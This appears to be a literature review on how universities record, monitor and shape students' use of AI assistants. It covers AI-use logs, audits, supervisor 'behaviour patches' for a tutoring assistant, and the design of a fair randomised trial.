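Two Australian lecturers, Elkhodr and Gide (2026), describe a similar format for coursework in *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy*. Students log whether they accept, modify or reject each AI output and justify the decision in 50 to 75 words. Elkhodr and Gide recommend giving 70% of the marks for the documented process and requiring students to reject some suggestions. They report that 73% of students verified AI output systematically with this guidance, but give no figure for students without it.

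*Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (Elkhodr and Gide, 2025) describes an assignment that required students to implement four AI suggestions, modify three and reject three. The required rejections are meant to prevent passive acceptance, but they can also force bad decisions. If nine of the ten suggestions were sound, students would have to reject at least two good ones. Because the quota fixes the number of rejections, that number can't be used to measure students' judgement.

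Logs can also become too long. A student who justified 100 suggestions over several drafts would write 5,000 to 7,500 words, about as much as a thesis chapter. Elkhodr and Gide suggest that teachers start with a log of only two or three key outputs, which seems much more realistic for a thesis.

### Can a record show how a text was made?

Records that students produce unsupervised have proved hard to verify. In *Embedding assurance within learning*, Elkhodr and Gide (2026) audited 25 group reports on cybersecurity. Students had to attach their complete AI conversations and log their decisions. Every report made at least one claim about the AI's output that the auditor could not trace to the attached conversation. Only three reports came close to being fully traceable, two from the ten undergraduate groups and one from the 15 postgraduate groups. One group wrote that the AI had "underestimated"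 a risk, but the attached conversation contained no rating of that risk.

Students may have left such gaps because they lost a conversation, used a second one or ran out of time, so the gaps don't prove that they invented anything. The auditor had also designed the assignment, which could have influenced the judgements. But the audit directly measured whether the records allowed tracing, and they mostly did not.

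*Beyond AI Delegation* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that an assessor can tell from a saved conversation whether a student guided the analysis or merely agreed with the AI, and that a portfolio containing such evidence is hard to fake. Many computing teachers doubt this. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where teachers warned that an AI agent can write a plausible account of work that never happened. One teacher had tried asking for videos, then found students using AI to write the scripts.

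Even a genuine conversation has to be interpreted. In *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026), an OpenAI model rated conversations volunteered by 19 final-year engineering students. It rated dependence on AI as low in two conversations, moderate in 15 and high in two. It gave students an average of 87 out of 100 for "human direction", meaning how much they had steered the work.

Nobody rated the conversations independently, so it is unclear what "moderate" dependence means. The scores also look doubtful. Three conversations had only one turn, so the student had no chance to correct or reject a reply. They still averaged 97 for human direction, compared with 85 for the other 16. A rating covers only the conversation submitted, so a student who had a different chatbot write the chapter could appear independent.

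To validate the ratings, experts could score the same conversations without seeing the model's scores. Researchers could then test whether students with high dependence ratings accept more flawed advice or do worse without AI. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) used several sources of evidence to validate its 20-item scale for undergraduates.

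Summaries can also change how a person judges a conversation. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), two evaluators assessed two students, first from raw conversations and then with a tool that summarised who had shaped each goal. Both found the tool faster, and one lowered both students' reliance ratings after using it. The lower ratings may have been more accurate, but we can't tell from two evaluators and no independent measure of reliance.

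### Do records discourage misuse?

None of these studies compared how much students misused AI with and without a record. Logs that students write themselves may deter little misuse, because students can leave out any AI use they want to hide. Akbar and colleagues report that, according to teachers at the workshop, students disclose only low-risk uses, or declare no use to avoid writing the details. Some students no longer recognise certain tools as AI.

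Having to explain the work later may matter more. Students told Wonkhe, a UK higher education website, that they question AI answers more closely when they will have to show they understand them. One biomedical science student uses AI for explanations and practice questions before an exam, but for coursework just wants help to finish. These are students' own accounts, and they concern future tests rather than logs, but they suggest that a record would discourage misuse mainly if a supervisor asked about it.

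### Do records make students think?

Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to scaffold*, came closest to testing whether logs help students learn. They studied 53 Saudi undergraduates in two existing English writing classes for 11 weeks. The 31 students in one class used a generative AI assistant and a language-feedback tool. For each major assignment, they logged their prompts, the outputs they consulted, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions. The 22 students in the other class followed the same syllabus without planned AI use.

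Both classes averaged 11.2 out of 20 on an essay at the start. At the end, the AI class averaged 15.2 and the other class 11.9. But the AI class also had lessons on writing prompts, comparing outlines, revising drafts, checking citations and limiting their reliance on AI, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the logs. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same tools and lessons and have only one group keep logs. Each condition also had only one class, so other differences between the classes could also have contributed to the gain. The paper does not specify whether students could use AI for the final essay, so they may not have written it unassisted.

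At the end, the AI class also rated its own critical thinking about digital sources at 90 out of 100, compared with 56 in the other class. But its students had just spent weeks practising the habits that the questionnaire asked about. The other class's average score changed by only 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21. This is possible only if 21 of the 22 students had exactly the same total both times and the other student's total changed by one point. People rarely answer 20 questions so consistently several weeks apart, so the data need checking.

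Elkhodr and Gide's 2025 study hints that students filling in logs think about little beyond what the instructions mention. It covered 18 groups, at least 13 of them in a postgraduate course, who designed a supermarket kiosk for customers including elderly people. When the instructions mentioned these customers' needs, 85% of groups considered them in writing the requirements. In the next task, groups had to explain each correction to an AI-generated system diagram. The instructions did not mention accessibility, and only 10% of groups included it. When the prompts returned, the figure rose to 90%. The drop may instead reflect that accessibility is less relevant to a diagram.

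No published trial seems to have randomly assigned students to keep a log or not, then tested their writing or judgement without AI, so it is unknown whether keeping a log for a year would make a doctoral student better at judging advice.

### Objections to monitoring, and possible replies

Students may make up their reasons afterwards or have an LLM write them. Either would make a log unreliable as evidence, but the effect on learning could differ. A student who reconstructs her reasons a week later still has to think about the change and may notice a mistake, whereas she may not think about it at all if an LLM writes them. A supervisor could ask for entries during drafting and discuss one at the next meeting, though a well-prepared student could still defend a reason she did not write.

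A log also can't cover tools that the student leaves out, and even volunteers may not supply everything. In *Generative AI use in college writing classes*, Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) studied students who were allowed to use AI and taught to use it responsibly. According to PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments*, 50 students shared their essays, but only 34 also supplied their ChatGPT conversations. An editor with a built-in chatbot would record more of a student's AI use, but not use on a phone.

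More complete monitoring raises objections about surveillance. Social Science Space criticises software that logs every keystroke and leaves teachers to sift through "forensic timelines". Bousmah acknowledges that chatbot conversations can also contain private reasoning or confidential research data. A student may stop asking a chatbot basic questions if her supervisor will read the conversation. One compromise is for her to keep the full record and share only the entries she wants to discuss. This protects her privacy but makes the record less useful for detecting misuse.

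Supervisors would also need time to read the records. In Elkhodr and Gide's audit, checking a report took about twice as long as ordinary marking. Honest students were also at a disadvantage, because they produced long appendices while others could submit polished tables with little evidence. A supervisor with an hour a week per student would do better to discuss one or two decisions that affect the argument than to read every AI conversation.

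Finally, students may be afraid to admit using AI. Fewer than 5% of dissertations filed in 2026 disclosed it. In Tao and colleagues' anonymous, ungraded activity, 59 of 129 students (46%) said they had used AI while drafting, including two who had it write the whole essay. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but students are probably more candid when their answers can't be held against them. Supervisors can't offer anonymity, but they can promise not to penalise permitted uses that students disclose.

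*Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (Rivera, 2026) describes a simple rule that avoids some of these problems. Rivera, a mathematician at Purdue University, requires his doctoral students to disclose whether and how they use AI in their studies and research, either at meetings or in anything they send him. He advises them to limit their use while developing their skills, and not to use a result from any source until they fully understand it. He also warns that he will ask probing questions about every claim they rely on, "down to first principles".

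This takes little extra reading, and the questions can expose a gap in understanding even if the disclosure is incomplete. They are less useful for judging whether the student could have produced the argument herself. Teachers at the computing workshop had seen students do well in oral assessments by carefully studying AI-generated work they could not have created. Rivera presents no test of his rule, and students who know he prefers them to use AI sparingly may still hesitate to tell him how much they use it.

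## Does changing how the assistant behaves protect students' skills?

Changing how an AI assistant answers can probably protect some skills, but no published trial seems to have tested this on graduate students' writing or research planning. The most encouraging result comes from the Turkish school trial, where a version of GPT-4 that gave hints largely avoided the harm caused by unrestricted access. An instruction to the assistant can make the student do some of the work before she gets the AI's answer, whereas a log or a supervisor's question usually comes afterward.

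### How a behaviour patch works

Susnjak and colleagues proposed behaviour patches in October 2025 as part of their assistant for doctoral students. A patch takes effect in four steps:

1. The student forwards one of the assistant's answers to her supervisor. The rest of the conversation stays private.
2. The supervisor corrects the answer and may attach a patch. This short instruction might require certain sources, rule out a method or make the assistant ask more questions before it answers.
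3. The system stores the correction and the patch with the student's other records.
4. Later answers follow the patch.

Each patch covers one student and one topic, so that a supervisor's habits do not become a rule for everyone.

The first step is a weakness because a student who thinks an answer is fine has little reason to forward it, and she is most likely to think so when she knows too little to see the flaw. She can also have the assistant prepare a progress summary for her supervisor when a task reaches a stage she has chosen, but she decides what goes into it.

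### A sample patch for a methods chapter

Suppose the student with the quiz study asks how to analyse the exam marks, then forwards the answer. Her supervisor might attach this invented patch:

> When she asks about the analysis in her methods chapter:
>
> 1. Ask what she would compare, and what besides the quizzes could explain a difference. Suggest a method only after she has replied.
> 2. Different teachers taught the two sections. If she overlooks this, ask how the sections differed. Do not describe a difference in marks as an effect of the quizzes.
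> 3. Comment on her sentences, but do not write new ones for the chapter.
> 4. Correct grammar without asking questions first.
> 5. Drop these rules on 31 March, or earlier if the design of the study changes.

The table shows how the assistant might answer the same question before and after.

| | Answer to "How should I analyse the exam marks?" |
|---|---|
| Before the patch | Use a t-test to compare the two sections' average marks. If p is below 0.05, you can conclude that weekly quizzes improve exam performance. I can draft this paragraph for you. |
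| After the patch | Which marks would you compare, and what besides the quizzes could make one section do better? Write two or three sentences about your plan. I will comment on them before we discuss which tests would fit. |

The first answer wrongly ignores the difference in teachers and makes the decision for her. The first rule addresses the lost practice, and the second addresses the error by supplying the missing fact. A supervisor who only corrected facts would make the assistant more accurate but might give the student less reason to check it.

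Susnjak and colleagues assessed the design without collecting new data. They judged it against five criteria, including internal coherence and expected usefulness. They also used published research to score common problems in supervision for severity and for how much an AI assistant could help. Slow feedback got the top score on both, which is a good reason to build the assistant but doesn't show that patches work.

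### Oral checks and work without the assistant

The design has other safeguards against the illusion of learning. For demanding tasks, supervisors could use patches to make the assistant lead with questions, so that students explain and compare options before accepting one. The assistant could also run short oral checks, in which a student explains a result, traces a proof or walks through her code aloud with little help. Susnjak and colleagues cite the production effect, in which people remember material better when they say it aloud than when they study it silently. Speaking aloud may help a student remember why she chose a method, but it is less clear that it would help her choose a method for a new problem.

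Students would also occasionally work with the assistant limited or switched off, and explain or reproduce the key steps of their research. This is the closest the design comes to an unassisted test, so it could reveal that the other safeguards had failed. But students can learn to explain work they could not have produced, so asking them to plan an analysis for an unfamiliar study would better test what they can do alone.

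Some teachers already combine similar measures. According to *China Science Daily* (2026), Ryan Thorpe, who teaches a writing course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, bars his students from asking AI for a finished answer but lets them generate three openings in different styles. They have to choose one, explain why, and hand in their drafts and revision history. Thorpe has also made the oral defence count for more of the grade. The article does not report any effect on students' writing.

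### What tests of similar tools measured

Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, came closest to testing a change in how the assistant behaves. They randomly assigned 24 students, only one of them a graduate student, to write a short opinion essay with no LLM, with limited access to Gemini 2.5 Flash, or with unlimited access to it. Students with limited access could send three prompts. A standing instruction kept the replies under 100 words and had the model offer outlines and questions instead of paragraphs to copy.

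Two writing consultants graded the essays, and all three groups averaged between 88% and 90%. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. In groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. Students with limited access used 35% of their prompts for major revisions and 20% for minor ones, while those with unlimited access used 36% for minor ones. A cap on prompts may therefore encourage students to save them for bigger problems.

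The experiment tested the cap, the word limit and the guidance-only rule together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. They may also have worked against one another. The model had no access to earlier prompts, so a student who answered one of its questions would have used a third of her allowed prompts on a reply that the model could not connect to its question.

Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, modelled an assistant called Writor on university writing centres, where tutors ask questions and react as readers but leave the rewriting to the student. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers tried it. They gave its balance of praise and criticism an average of 3.8 out of 5, but its overall helpfulness only 3.0. Based on their general impressions of the alternatives, they generally thought its feedback was better than other generative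 AI's and worse than a writing centre's. The study did not test Writor with students revising their own coursework, so it provides no evidence about learning.

*Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 undergraduates in a first-year writing course at a US university used a tool called VISAR for a week to revise essays they had already drafted. VISAR shows an essay as a map of claims and evidence, suggests counterarguments and points out weak logic. It can also regenerate a deliberately rough draft.

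An expert scored 37 of the essays. Students who made more use of the suggestions about evidence, counterarguments and logic wrote clearer claims, while students who regenerated drafts more often wrote weaker ones. This fits the idea that students learn less when the AI does the writing, but students with poor drafts may just have had more reason to regenerate them.

In one section, 14 students took the same eight-question quiz on argumentative writing before and after using VISAR, and their average rose from 5.8 to 7.5. The quiz covered rules, such as whether every main claim needs evidence, so it measured knowledge of writing rather than the ability to write. There was no comparison group, so the writing course the students were taking or their having seen the questions before could also explain the rise.

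*AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Melbourne project course in which teams of five master's students built software for outside clients. An LLM (GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, GPT-4 in 2024) used a checklist to comment on each change that students submitted to it. The researchers designed it to criticise the code without supplying a corrected version.

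In 2023, several teams tried to submit almost all their code at once, which contributed to 227 failed requests. The researchers then blocked oversized requests and explained how to submit smaller ones, and no requests failed in 2024. Students made further changes after 32% of successful reviews in 2023 and 33% in 2024.

These later changes are weak evidence that students acted on the advice. In the example that Oliveira and colleagues trace in detail, the LLM commented mainly on missing documentation and readability, but the students' next ten changes included fixes to login and error handling. The students might have made some of those changes anyway.

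The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Use | Satisfaction or opinion | Quality of the work | Unassisted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christenson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, by experts | Yes, of experts | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a quiz on writing concepts |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in 2023 | No, only whether changes followed | No |

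### Do students choose tools that make them work?

When Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, tried AI tools in his course that kept asking students to explain their reasoning and compare answers, some students did not want to use them because they took longer. These students preferred ChatGPT, which gave them the answer. *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports this in a summary of a *Nature* feature, but does not report how many students felt this way.

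A Hechinger Report column describes research by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that found students asking for direct answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers could not tell whether the questions came from a take-home exam or a practice test. The columnist calls it "wishful thinking" to expect redesigned assignments and better guidance to stop students from taking shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that students naturally choose features that support thinking when a tool offers them. About 71% of the actions recorded in VISAR were in its argument map, and only 6% were requests to regenerate a draft. But these percentages exaggerate the difference, because a student who edits ten boxes in the map generates ten actions, while one request can replace much of her text. Four of the 66 sessions also had exceptionally heavy use of the map. Students first used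 VISAR in class after an instructor had demonstrated it. Its logs could not record whether they also used ChatGPT.

Use of the Melbourne tool fell from 93% of teams in 2023 to 50% in 2024. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off and that students had become more selective. Grading may also have contributed, because in 2024 the teachers dropped a reflective report on code review that had been worth 8% of the course mark in 2023. The 2024 figures are hard to interpret because they cover 34 teams, although only 26 students consented to take part.

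Students sometimes choose the harder option. One doctoral student in the UK focus groups built a chatbot that answered questions with more questions, and more of the MBA students preferred GAMER PAT than preferred other AI. Even with unlimited access to the LLM, six of the eight students in Christenson and colleagues' experiment started writing before they consulted it, though the rules barred them from having it write the whole essay. Students seem more willing to use a demanding tool if they chose it themselves or will have to perform without it later, and neither condition applies to a patch that a supervisor imposes a week before a deadline.

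### How a patch could fail

Students can most easily avoid a patch by opening another chatbot. They might keep the supervised assistant for questions they are happy to think about and take the rest to ChatGPT, in which case the patch would have no effect on the work they most needed to practise. Supervisors could reduce the temptation by explaining each rule's purpose and letting the student help write it.

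The model may also stop following the instruction. Of 25 experts who reported whether Writor had ever given them text they could copy, four said it had. Liu and colleagues checked those four experts' chats and found copyable text in 5 of 94 replies, or about 5%. At that rate, a 20-reply conversation would have roughly a two-in-three chance of containing copyable text. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers checked only the chats of people who had reported it. If none of the other chats contained copyable text, the overall rate was about 2%, and the chance for a 20-reply conversation was about one in three.

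An occasional sentence starter does little harm, but some of the text appeared late in longer conversations, so a persistent student might be able to get more. A supervisor could test a patch by asking for a finished paragraph after a long exchange. The student could also remove the patch, because Susnjak and colleagues let students edit or delete items in the store that holds it. The designers would need to decide whether to exempt patches from this rule.

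A supervisor's mistake could do more damage in a patch than in a meeting. If a supervisor wrote a patch wrongly stating that both sections sat the same exam, the assistant would repeat the error every time the student asked about her analysis, and she might trust it more because it came from her supervisor. Even a correct rule can become outdated, for example if she obtains students' earlier marks and changes the design. The proposed patch history would help someone trace an error but not notice it. An expiry date and a standing invitation to challenge the rules would help more.

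There is also a good reason to limit each patch to one student and topic, though supervisors might be tempted to save time by giving every student the same one. *China Science Daily* quotes Ma Yonghong, a Beihang University professor who interviewed 20 supervisors. Many of them complained that several doctoral students' proposals had become almost identical since the students began using AI. A shared list of preferred methods could make this worse.

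Finally, the assistant's questions can become a nuisance. A student who asks for help 30 times a week and spends two minutes answering questions each time will spend an hour a week on them, about as long as many students spend with their supervisor. She may start typing "not sure" to get past them. As with written reasons, answering is worth the time only for decisions that matter, so the sample patch exempts grammar.

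### A fair trial of patches

A trial would have to separate the effect of better information from that of the questions. Researchers could recruit doctoral students who are about to plan their first study and randomly assign them to three groups that all use the same model.

| Group | Assistant applies the supervisor's corrections | Assistant asks for the student's plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | No | No |
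| Correcting patch | Yes | No |
| Questioning patch | Yes | Yes |

Supervisors would correct forwarded answers and write both kinds of patch for every student. Software would then apply the patch for the student's group, or no patch if the group wasn't assigned one. This way, every student would get the same kind of attention from a supervisor. If supervisors wrote patches for only some students, any benefit might come from the extra thought they gave those projects.

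The main outcome should be students' scores on an unassisted test, taken at the start, after a year and three months after that. Students would plan the analysis of an unfamiliar study with a hidden flaw, such as groups taught by different teachers, and write a page of the methods section. Experts would score the answers without knowing which assistant each student had used.

A second test could draw on the task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), in which people make a civic decision from unfamiliar documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. The task measures how well people reason instead of asking them how critically they think. Researchers should also record how long students take to write their actual thesis chapters and how good the chapters are, because a change to the assistant that improved test scores but delayed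 the thesis by months would be hard to recommend.

Students would report each week which other AI tools they had used, and researchers would check a sample of conversations to see whether the model had followed its instructions. The main analysis should keep all students in their original groups, including those who moved to ChatGPT. Comparing only the students who kept using the patch would make it look more effective than it is, since the most motivated students are probably the most likely to keep using it.

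Students who leave also make an effect harder to detect. Suppose a questioning patch raises unassisted scores by 0.3 standard deviations, about as much as the patent lawyers gained. Researchers would need about 175 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If half the students switched to another chatbot and gained nothing, the average effect would fall to 0.15 and the number needed would rise to about 700 per group. Adjusting for first-test scores could roughly halve that number if those scores correlated strongly (about 0.7) with later ones. The trial would still need more than 1,000 students in total, so several universities would have to run it together.
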